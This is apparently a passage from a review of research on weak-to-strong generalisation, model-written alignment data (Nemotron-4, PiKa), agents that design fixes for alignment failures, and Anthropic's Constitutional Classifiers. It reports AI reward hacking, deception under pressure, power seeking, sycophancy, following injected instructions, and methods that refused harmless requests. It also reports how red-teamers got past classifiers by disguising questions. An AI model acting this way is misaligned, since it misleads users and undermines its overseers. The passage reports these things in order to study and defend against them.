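A developer who can afford a limited number of examples may have several places to collect them, without knowing which has the most overlap. Shin and colleagues use an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, a standard way of dividing trials between options of unknown value. They draw one batch from each source, run the detector, and then repeatedly draw from the source with the highest score:

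score = detected overlap / examples drawn + √(2 ln T / n)

T is the total number of rounds and n is the number already spent on that source. The first term favours sources that look good, and the second favours sources the developer has hardly tried.

Suppose a budget of 1,000 examples is split into 20 rounds of 50, and every batch has exactly 10% overlap if it comes from source A and 40% if it comes from source B. After one round each, the second term is about 2.45 for both, so A scores 2.55 and B scores 2.85. The rule draws from B, whose score falls to 2.13, so it draws from A next. By the end it has drawn 7 rounds from A and 13 from B.

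| Plan | Examples from A | Examples from B | Overlap examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| UCB rule | 350 | 650 | 295 |
| One trial batch each, then only B | 50 | 950 | 385 |
| Only B, with its density known in advance | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |

The rule does better than an equal split but captures less than a third of the possible gain. It is slow to favour the better source because n counts rounds, so a batch of 50 examples has no more weight than a single observation. A simple trial would do better here, because the sampling error in the difference between two batches of 50 is about 8 percentage points, much less than the true difference of 30. The UCB rule suits longer collections with many sources or smaller differences between them. It guarantees that the average shortfall from the best source shrinks roughly in proportion to √(K ln T / t), where K is the number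 of sources and t the number of rounds so far.

That guarantee assumes that the detector identifies overlap correctly. If it instead finds 80% of overlap examples and wrongly includes 20% of the others, A would appear to have 26% overlap and B 44%. B still looks better, but its lead shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. If the detector made more false detections on A than on B, A could appear to have more overlap than B.

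### How well overlap predicted the gains

Shin and colleagues ran their main experiments with the same two models as EleutherAI's replication, on 19 of its datasets. They trained linear probes instead of fine-tuning whole models. For each dataset, they built equal-sized training sets whose share of detected overlap examples ranged from 0% to 100%.

Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap, but the benefit differed between datasets. In the best cases, the student was nearly as accurate as a model trained on true labels. In others, it did about as well as its supervisor or slightly better, and it could do worse where overlap was scarce or detection unreliable. The paper plots a curve for each dataset but gives no average gain, so its results are hard to compare with the PGR figures from other studies.

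More accurate labels may also explain part of the improvement. The detector selects overlap examples partly by the weak model's confidence, and confident labels are more often correct. In Anthropic's preference data, about 90% of the examples outside the overlap group were hard-only, so raising the overlap share mostly meant replacing doubtful labels with confident ones. A stricter test on real data would compare overlap examples with easy-only examples whose labels are equally accurate.

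Shin and colleagues made this distinction in a simulation where they knew which patterns each example contained. Adding easy-only examples did not improve the student on hard-only cases, even though those examples had reliable labels. Adding hard-only examples did not help either, because their labels were too noisy. Adding overlap examples helped a lot, mainly on hard-only cases. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the simulation had the two separate sets of features that the theory assumes.

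The simulation also tested errors in detecting overlap. Mistaking hard-only examples for overlap considerably reduced the benefit of each added example, while mistaking easy-only ones did little harm until about 30% of the selected examples were wrong. Beyond that point, the student relied too heavily on the easy features, which is the shortcut that the film example allows.

Filtering by confidence alone has a related problem. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that removing uncertain weak labels improved performance at first and then reduced it. The remaining labels were more accurate, but the filter had removed many hard questions and changed the mix of subjects. The similarity step in overlap detection is meant to avoid this by keeping confident examples that resemble hard ones.

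Selection can also make the dataset too small. On PAWS, a training set made only of examples detected as overlap has 663 examples, instead of the full 5,000. The equal-size comparisons show which mixture is better for a given number of examples, but not whether discarding the rest is worthwhile.

Shin and colleagues tested source selection on two artificial sources, with 90% and 10% detected overlap. They highlight Amazon reviews and DREAM, a dataset of questions about dialogues, where the UCB rule did better than random sampling, but caution that they do not always expect such results. A developer is also unlikely to find two sources that differ so sharply.

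Further experiments suggest that overlap is partly a property of the data, not only of one model. On nine datasets, the supervisor was a program that combined several crude labelling rules, and the student was a small neural network. On many of them, the student outperformed the supervisor as overlap increased. Overlap examples detected with a neural network were also useful for training XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

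Developers could also select data according to whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier to predict this on science questions. The classifier transferred to some degree to reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. Such transfer matters because developers would have few true labels for training a new classifier on each hard task.

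### Training one student in several capabilities

Overlap density concerns one task at a time, but a chatbot needs many abilities. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained students jointly on weak labels for eight datasets, covering mathematics, science, planning, logic, time, facts and common sense. They used Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters.

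One student trained on all the tasks did about as well as separate students trained on each. Replacing the mathematics labels with those of a smaller, worse model, or removing mathematics altogether, hardly changed the student's other abilities. A developer could therefore improve the labels for one ability without expecting much change in the others. But these tasks have short answers that are marked right or wrong against a reference, and helpfulness and harmlessness may interfere with each other more than mathematics and common sense do.

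### Why a student's own labels made it worse

Since the student outperformed its supervisor, Zhou and colleagues tried using it as the next supervisor, a method called self-bootstrapping. They had the trained student relabel the data, then trained a second version of the same model on those labels. This made performance worse. Mixing the student's labels with the original weak labels worked better than using the student's labels alone, but worse than using the weak labels alone.

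This decline is surprising because the student's labels were more accurate overall than the weak model's. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence and a lack of variety. Relabelling replaced some of the weak model's correct labels with the student's mistakes, and training then reinforced the student's existing answers. They inferred overconfidence from the pattern of errors and did not measure the student's confidence, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

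The source of the errors in training labels may matter as much as their number. A stronger student may not learn a weak model's errors, because they can resemble noise. If the labels come from the student itself, a second copy trained on them is already inclined to make the same errors. This fits Burns and colleagues' early tests with errors that were hard to imitate.

Some uses of a student's own predictions don't have this effect. The confidence loss in OpenAI's experiments also strengthens the student's predictions, but it keeps the weak labels in the training target. Bootstrapping on chess passed labels to a larger model at each step, whereas here the second student was no more capable than the first.

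### Selection by a reward model

Zhou and colleagues instead used the student's predictions to decide which weak labels to keep. They trained a binary classifier, which they call a reward model although it learns from no human judgements. Its positive examples were answers on which the weak model and the student agreed, and its negative examples were the student's answers where the two disagreed. They then applied the classifier to all the weak labels and kept those it classed as positive.

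A hypothetical example shows why this can help. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the weak model answers 60 correctly and the student answers 70 correctly. Both are correct on 55, and they give the same wrong answer on 15 others. They therefore agree on 70 questions, and 79% of those shared answers are correct, compared with 60% of the original weak labels. On the other 30 questions, only half of the student's answers are correct.

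The 15 shared mistakes remain among the positive examples, so the reward model may learn to accept similar errors. Shared mistakes are likely because the student learned from the weak model's labels. The paper's proof does not resolve this problem because it assumes that agreement means higher accuracy.

The final student first trained on all the weak labels and then on the selected ones. Skipping the first stage gave worse results, which again suggests that a broad but flawed dataset has some value. The selected labels were more accurate than either the weak model's or the student's. They also included a relatively high share of cases where the weak model was right and the student was wrong. Self-bootstrapping would have overwritten the correct labels in those cases.

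With the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the average PGR rose from about 30% to about 50%. The method made little difference for the 7-billion-parameter student, whose weak labels were already mostly correct. In another test, with students of up to 72 billion parameters, it kept PGR above 30% and did better than plain training. Results differed greatly between tasks, and on SCAN, the planning dataset, PGR stayed close to zero with or without selection.

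In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues used the true answers to remove every wrong weak label. Students did best with this filtering, which gives some idea of how much selection could improve. Developers could not filter this way on tasks that people cannot judge.

### From selecting examples to generating them

In both studies, a model supplied only the labels, and the inputs came from existing datasets. No selection rule can find much overlap in a source that contains very little. A generative model could in principle write the missing examples. Shin and colleagues named synthetic data generation as a direction for future work when they presented their paper at ICLR in 2025. *The Overlap Paradigm*, a LessWrong post reviewing their work, similarly recommends engineering datasets to have more overlap.

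As far as is known, no published study has generated examples, rather than selecting existing ones, to raise overlap density and then trained a student on them. The nearest work, *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025), examines generating extra training images where the feature that a network learns fastest is missing. Its analysis finds that copying existing images and generating new ones both make learning more even, but that copies add noise to training because the same image can appear several times in one batch. This favours generating new images over repeating existing ones. The paper does not show that a weak supervisor could label the new examples correctly, or that they would teach a student to handle cases its supervisor cannot.

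Generating overlap data, unlike selecting it, also depends on having the correct label first. To turn "I kept checking my watch" into an overlap review, the generator has to identify the review as negative so that it adds "horrible" and not "incredible". A weak generator would often choose the wrong word, and the supervisor would then confidently give the wrong label. A strong generator might choose correctly, but the student would then be learning from the strong model's own judgement, much as in self-bootstrapping. Generated reviews might also repeat the same few obvious words, which would encourage the student to rely on them.

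A fair test would train separate students on equal numbers of generated overlap examples, real overlap examples and generated easy-only examples, then compare their accuracy on real hard-only cases with trustworthy labels. A higher score from the overlap detector would not be enough, because generated text could resemble hard examples in style without containing the pattern that makes them hard.

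## Nemotron-4 and other alignment datasets written mostly by models

The weak models in OpenAI's experiments supplied only labels, but a developer building a working chatbot often needs models to write the requests, conversations and responses too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an early large-scale example, in which models wrote over 98% of the data used to align a language model with 340 billion parameters. Newer models have long since surpassed Nemotron-4, but the report is detailed enough to show where human judgement entered the dataset.

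### From generated prompts to preference pairs

NVIDIA generated its own prompts so that it could control the mix of tasks and subjects. The first generator was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI. Mixtral listed broad topics and then subtopics. Adding some that people had collected brought the total to about 3,000. Mixtral then wrote questions on each topic, such as "What is machine learning?" These were usually very short, so it rewrote them to be more specific. For questions about a given text, NVIDIA supplied real web documents. Maths and coding prompts started from lists of 17,000 mathematical and 12,000 Python keywords. Other prompts included a requirement that a program could check, such as answering in three paragraphs.

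NVIDIA also included real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It had Mixtral answer both the real and the generated prompts, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers to the generated prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average, so NVIDIA infers that the real requests were harder. This is a simple measurement of synthetic-data drift, since a model asked for varied prompts wrote easier ones than real users did.

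NVIDIA then expanded the prompts into three-turn dialogues. A model wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns, with instructions that gave the user a distinct personality. NVIDIA removed polite phrases such as "Thank you for..." from the user's turns to make them more realistic. It then scored each dialogue with its reward model and discarded those below a threshold.

To make preference pairs, NVIDIA had several intermediate versions of the chatbot answer each prompt. If a maths problem had a known answer, or a program could check the response, NVIDIA preferred a correct response to an incorrect one. Most prompts had no such check. For these, NVIDIA at first had a language model compare two responses twice, in opposite orders, and kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed. It later used its reward model instead. On the pairs that were hard to tell apart in RewardBench, a public test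 of such judgements, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the language-model judge 54%, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### What the human labels were for

NVIDIA says it used about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Of these, 10,000 were demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and the other 10,000 formed HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that it used to train the reward model and in later preference training. The reward model scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, then combined the scores. NVIDIA found that this made the reward model less likely to favour a response merely because it was long.

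| Training stage | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Code fine-tuning | About 800,000 | Generated coding problems and solutions |
| General fine-tuning | 200,000 | A mixture of tasks, including the dialogues |
| Direct preference optimisation | 160,000 | Pairs whose preferred response passed a strict quality filter |
| Reward-aware preference optimisation | 300,000 | Pairs that passed a looser filter |

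Code accounts for much of the synthetic share. If all 10,000 human demonstrations went into general fine-tuning, they made up 5% of that stage. The count of 20,000 also seems to leave out some human work, because the training mixture included real users' prompts and several existing datasets with human annotations.

The reward model was trained on only 10,000 human preferences, but it filtered the dialogues and ranked most of the preference pairs. A systematic error in those human labels could therefore have affected nearly all the data outside the coding stage.

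The last stage made further use of the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate stage of reinforcement learning. It increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, whether the rejected response is terrible or almost as good. NVIDIA's reward-aware version instead tries to match the size of the difference:

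L = D[β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ‖ η(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_l))]

π(y|x) is the probability the chatbot gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability before this stage of training. The preferred response is y_c, the rejected one is y_l, and r is the reward model's score. β and η are scaling constants. D converts the gaps on either side of the ‖ sign into probabilities and penalises the difference between them.

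NVIDIA set η to 1, so scores of 2 and −1 give a target probability of 95%, while scores of 0.2 and 0 give only 55%. DPO would keep pushing both pairs towards 100%, which could teach the chatbot to avoid a good response. After three rounds of the new method, the share of prompts on which the chatbot followed every checkable instruction rose from 61.7% to 79.9%. Some of this gain may have come from the larger dataset and additional training rather than the new loss.

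### Iterative weak-to-strong alignment

NVIDIA aligned intermediate versions of Nemotron-4 while it was still pretraining the base model. In the first round, it fine-tuned an early version, 340B-Interm-1-Base, on data generated by Mixtral. The resulting chatbot performed better than Mixtral and generated the data for the second round, which NVIDIA used to align a later and stronger base model. Further rounds of generation and refinement followed.

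NVIDIA calls this iterative weak-to-strong alignment and cites Burns and colleagues as its inspiration, but the set-up is quite different:

| | OpenAI's basic experiment | Nemotron-4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the weaker model supplies | Labels for existing inputs | Prompts, dialogues and whole responses |
| What makes it "weak" | Smaller size and less pretraining | Lower scores on several evaluations, regardless of size |
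| Filter | None | A reward model, or a language-model judge in early rounds |
| Reliable supervision during training | None for the student | Human demonstrations and preferences, and known maths answers |
| Comparison with full supervision | The same strong model trained on true labels | None |

PGR can't be calculated without a fully supervised version of the same model. The first intermediate base model was also better than Mixtral's base model, so its advantage after alignment training may have come mostly from pretraining. NVIDIA built the reward model on Nemotron-4's own base model and trained it on human preferences, so it was not a weak supervisor either.

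NVIDIA concludes that the teacher does not impose a ceiling on the student. The results support this in a practical sense, since a stronger model learned to be a better assistant from data that a weaker one wrote, but they do not show how much of the stronger model's ability that data failed to bring out. NVIDIA attributes the progress between rounds to both better base models and better data, but the main text gives no scores that separate the two effects.

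The final chatbot did well for an open model of its time. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests judged by a language model, it scored 54.2, while Qwen-2-72B-Instruct scored 48.1. It was weaker at coding, scoring 73.2% on the HumanEval test against Qwen's 86.0%, even though most of its fine-tuning examples were code. Human annotators compared it with a version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts and preferred Nemotron-4 in 28.2% of cases and GPT-4 in 25.2%, with ties in the rest. A three-point difference on so few prompts could easily be chance, but the result suggests the two models were close.

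Safety results were more mixed. Nemotron-4 scored comparably to Llama-3-70B-Instruct on NVIDIA's own safety classifier, but it passed fewer than 30% of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. It also complied with some direct requests for malware. These failures may be partly because harmlessness was not one of the five qualities in the human preference data.

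### PiKa's smaller and harder dataset

NVIDIA generated more than a million examples, but Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PiKa* that far fewer can suffice if the prompts are difficult. Their supervised fine-tuning dataset has 30,000 examples, a tenth as many as the earlier synthetic dataset Magpie-Pro. For each example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a different persona, such as a specialist in medicine or law, and asked it to write a request that required expert knowledge. They filtered the requests, had GPT-4o write several answers to each, and used a separate reward model to choose the best. GPT-4o rated the average difficulty of the requests at 7.39 out of 10, compared with 2.65 for Magpie-Pro.

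The table compares the official chatbot version of Llama-3-8B with versions fine-tuned from the same base model on PiKa and on other public datasets. The chat scores show how often GPT-4o preferred a model's response to one from an older version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for response length. The last column averages the scores on six tests with known answers.

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Tests with known answers |
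|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiKa | 30,000 | 32.8% | 33.5% | 63.5% |
| Magpie-Pro | 300,000 | 24.1% | 23.9% | 63.2% |
| WildChat, from real conversations with ChatGPT | 652,000 | 14.8% | 11.7% | 64.0% |
| Meta's official training | More than 10 million | 28.4% | 24.5% | 67.4% |

The chat results are impressive for such a small dataset, but the model trained on PiKa did not match the official model on tests with known answers. It scored 52.8% on elementary mathematics, compared with 71.7% for the official model. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the small share of mathematical prompts in PiKa. The claim that it outperforms a model trained on ten million examples therefore holds only for chat benchmarks judged by a model.

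To test the effect of difficulty, they trained on three sets of 10,000 examples with average difficulty ratings of 2.91, 3.64 and 7.39. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 21.9% to 24.4% and then 31.0%. Training on a set generated without personas gave only 13.8%, even though its difficulty of 3.11 was slightly above that of the easiest set with personas, so the personas mattered as well. Harder requests may also have led GPT-4o to write more detailed answers, in which case some of the gain came from the responses rather than the prompts.

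PiKa partly addresses the problem NVIDIA found with easy generated prompts, but its prompts could drift towards requests that only experts would make. GPT-4o rated the requests 8.98 out of 10 for realism and practicality, though this is a model's opinion of what people would ask. PiKa also gives little evidence about supervising superhuman systems, because GPT-4o was much more capable than the students that learned from it.

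### Agents that choose the data and the training method

People designed the pipelines for Nemotron-4 and PiKa. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this design work to AI agents. The agents tried to correct ten specific kinds of misbehaviour, and could propose both the training data and the training method. Anthropic's April 2026 study had used agents to search for better weak-to-strong methods.

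Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, described its proposed method in a short paper and wrote the code. Once a monitoring model approved the code, the agent could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results. The rules prohibited using benchmark data, copying the agent's own behaviour into the model, or generating data with a larger model.

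Training was scored on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 63%, but the geometric mean would be only 43%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

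| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed by the best method | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | 96% | Choosing between reward and ethics in text games |
| Deception | Contradicting its own belief under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% | Tasks for an agent with tools |
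| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unseen kind of jailbreak |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% | Cases under the EU's data-protection law |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for an advantage | 41% | Unseen text games |
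| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries against sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | Repeated pressure to accept a false premise |

### A generated dataset against deception

The best method for deception shows what such a dataset can contain. The target was Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that could answer a neutral question correctly but often changed its answer under pressure. These are the main types of example, some with invented wording:

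| Type | Input | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | "What is the capital of Australia?" | Canberra |
| Pressure | The same question, with a $200 tip for saying what the user wants to hear | Canberra |
| False premise | A request to continue truthfully after "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | A brief correction, then Canberra |
| True premise | The same request after "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | Canberra, without a correction |
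| Format instruction | A question that asks for a bulleted answer | An answer in that format |
| Ordinary request | An unrelated task | Gemma's usual response |

The dataset pairs each false premise with a true one that differs only in being correct. If it had only false premises, Gemma could learn to contradict everything. The format examples address a similar problem, because a model that learns to ignore pressure at the end of a prompt might also learn to ignore legitimate instructions there.

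The finished dataset had about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The agent took 280 questions and 160 ordinary requests from a public collection, without using the human answers. It also wrote tables of 50 simple facts, such as capitals and currencies, and a program created false statements by shifting each answer to the wrong row. Gemma itself wrote the target answers, and the program added the short corrections and made some format changes.

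Zhou and colleagues had found that training a student on its own labels made it worse. Here, by contrast, Gemma's answers to neutral prompts, where it did well, became the targets for prompts with pressure, where it did badly. The data therefore trained Gemma to be consistent, but not necessarily to be right. The agent's description doesn't mention checking whether Gemma's neutral answers were true. This fits the benchmark, which counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's own belief.

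This way of building data was common among the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. About 94% used templates or programs, 88% used a public dataset and 74% used the target model's own output.

However, data alone may not explain the gains. In a separate sycophancy test, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning but let them build any data they liked within the rules. Their best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one additional training term, which makes the model match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each setup was run only once, and on one failure, but the differences are large. For seven of the ten failures, there was also almost no correlation between a method's score and the number of examples.

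### Held-out tests and human competitors

For all ten failures, the method with the highest development score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks came from new datasets, but the tests for power seeking and privacy used other parts of a benchmark that the agents had already worked on. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

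Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the target, and a judge scores the target's worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure. For deception, the score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to 1, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the development benchmarks. The benchmark gains carried over much better for prompt injection, where the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

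Success also depended on using several benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out test. On two other benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, there was almost no average gain on unseen benchmarks.

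Anthropic's accompanying summary says that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the full report makes a weaker claim. Accuracy at following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. These declines passed the check because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas for them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

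The comparison heavily favours the agents, which could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Choosing the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic's headline figures for deception add to the imbalance by comparing the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, with the average of all six human ideas, which closed 20%. Anthropic reports an advantage of only 20% over the best human idea.

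That human idea was also very similar to the agents' winning method. Both trained Gemma to repeat its own honest answers under pressure, but the human idea concentrated on prompts where Gemma had given in. Chen and colleagues accept that the test was not a direct contest and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. However, in 30 further runs, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

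Another experiment was closer to aligning a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8, but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, as measured by Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8 reached 72%.

Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the early version had already received some training on alignment data, and the experiment targeted and measured only ten failures, whereas production training has to cover many more. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

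### Do model judges prefer their own style?

If similar models write the data, select the best examples and grade the result, a student may learn to please the judge without becoming more useful to people. PiKa is especially open to this objection, because GPT-4o wrote the data, rated their quality and was the main judge of the trained models. Yin and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval 2 comparison with two other judges, again adjusting for length:

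| Judge | Official model | Magpie-Pro | PiKa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 24.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 | 16.0% | 9.5% | 19.3% |

The ranking stayed the same, so it does not depend on GPT-4o alone. But all three judges and the generator are OpenAI models, so they may share preferences. Without the length adjustment, GPT-4.1-mini slightly preferred the model trained on Magpie-Pro. PiKa also showed no advantage on tests with known answers, as expected if it mainly improved style, although those tests do not measure how helpful a long answer is.

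A general preference for OpenAI's writing cannot explain all of the results, because ChatGPT wrote the responses in WildChat and the model trained on them still scored far below the official Llama model. A better test would have people, or judge models from several developers, compare the responses without being told which model wrote them.

NVIDIA's human evaluation is a more independent check. Annotators considered 79.4% of Nemotron-4's responses the right length, against 74.0% for GPT-4, so selection by the reward model had not made the chatbot unusually long-winded. NVIDIA did not compare Nemotron-4 with a chatbot trained on data selected by people, so the evaluation does not establish that the reward model chose the best training examples. The reward model's accuracy fell to 67.4% on a group of older preference datasets. NVIDIA suggests this was because the model had not been trained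 on them, which would mean that it had partly learned the standards of one group of annotators.

Style is less of a concern in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, because the target models wrote most of their own training responses and some benchmarks used fixed scoring rules. But Claude models designed the methods, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the Petri tests of the winning methods.

A safety judge can also reward unhelpful behaviour. Chen and colleagues added a check for incoherent text, which the judge would rate as harmless, and another for refusing harmless requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but refused too often, and the best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 methods that failed a check in that run, 69 refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model did.

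## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Alignment training changes the chatbot, but people still find jailbreaks that get past it. A safety classifier adds a second barrier, which a developer can retrain without changing the chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained such classifiers on harmful examples that models had written.

Anthropic built the classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable help with many separate steps, so a universal jailbreak would be far more useful to them than a trick that worked once. Genuine requests of this kind are rare, so there is little real data to train the classifiers on.

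### From written rules to training examples

The process starts with a constitution, which here is a list of forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics cover obtaining, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The permitted list is much longer and includes ordinary chemistry, other harmless subjects such as gardening, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. The classifier screens only for chemical weapons content, so the chatbot's own safety training has to deal with counterfeiting.

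The team then builds the training set in five steps:

1. A helpful-only model, which Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, writes requests on all the topics.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. A second model removes refusals, because even a helpful-only model sometimes declines.
4. Further processing creates variations by translating or paraphrasing the text, changing the chatbot's standing instructions, or imitating the style of known jailbreaks. It can also combine these changes.
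5. The team adds a pool of harmless requests and answers from outside contractors.

The table follows two topics through the process, with invented requests.

| Step | Permitted topic | Forbidden topic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The chemistry of cooking and baking | Purifying restricted chemicals |
| Generated request | "Why does bread turn brown in the oven?" | A request for a purification method |
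| Generated answer | An explanation of browning | Detailed instructions, and a separate harmless answer |
| Filter | Keeps the explanation | Removes any answer that declines to help |
| Variations | The same exchange in French | The same exchange translated, reworded or disguised |

The filter matters because each answer is labelled according to the instructions given to the generator, regardless of what it wrote. Without the filter, a refusal to write a harmful answer would enter the training set labelled "harmful", and the classifier could learn to block refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that off-topic answers also made classifiers worse.

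Models supplied the harmful examples in the dataset and some of the harmless ones. People supplied the other harmless examples, but Anthropic did not include its users' conversations among them.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The 2025 systems had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's request, and the output classifier read only the chatbot's answer. Users see an answer appear word by word, so the output classifier had to score it after every token. If a score passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer.

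During training, the classifier minimised this loss for an answer of T tokens:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ CE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

The label y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. p_k is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after reading the first k tokens, and CE is cross-entropy, as in OpenAI's confidence loss. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

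The probability p_k combines two quantities:

p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · max(s_1, …, s_k)

s_k is the classifier's score at token k alone, and the second term is the highest score so far. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Suppose that an answer has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. Leaving out the L_NTP term, the loss is:

| Stage of training | p after each token | Loss if the answer is harmless | Loss if the answer is harmful |
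|---|---|---|---|
| Start (ω = 0) | 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 | 2.07 | 3.73 |
| Last quarter (ω = 1) | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.32 | 2.75 |

In use, the score of 0.8 might already have stopped the answer, and a low score on the next token could not restore it. The later form of the loss therefore penalises a false alarm more heavily and does not require a correct alarm to be repeated at every token. Sharma and colleagues did not use the maximum from the start because only the highest-scoring token would then affect training, which can make training unstable.

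One remaining weakness is that the loss applies the whole answer's label to every opening portion of it. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and the loss trains the classifier to score those as harmful too. Anthropic changed this part of the method in 2026.

To check whether the output classifier blocked answers early enough, Sharma and colleagues cut off the answers to 10,000 simulated attacks at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. A model flagged 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of all attempts, as already containing harmful information.

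### The two systems of 2025

Sharma and colleagues report results for two main systems, and it is easy to credit one with the achievements of the other.

| | Red-teamed prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Base model for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Main test in the paper | Attacks by people over at least 3,000 hours | Generated attacks |
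| Result | No universal jailbreak | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | Refused about 44% | Refused 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team the prototype, which means trying to break it so that its developer can fix it. About 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered each of them up to $15,000 to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. No single report contained more than five answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's, though the best red-teamer got six across several reports.

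This is strong evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but it refused 44% of users' requests, which is too many for a commercial chatbot. A classifier that blocks so much traffic will also block many attacks that a more discriminating one would miss. The most successful red-teamers often made a question look innocent, or obtained very long answers that earned points from the automatic grader without being very useful. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the grader was weaker than the classifiers.

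For the later system, the researchers generated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons by combining known jailbreak techniques with changes such as translation. They kept only attacks that worked on a helpful-only model, so the 86% success rate applies to these selected attacks, not to jailbreaks in general. A held-out group of 5,681 attempts used techniques absent from the training data. The exact figure of 4.4% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the paper.

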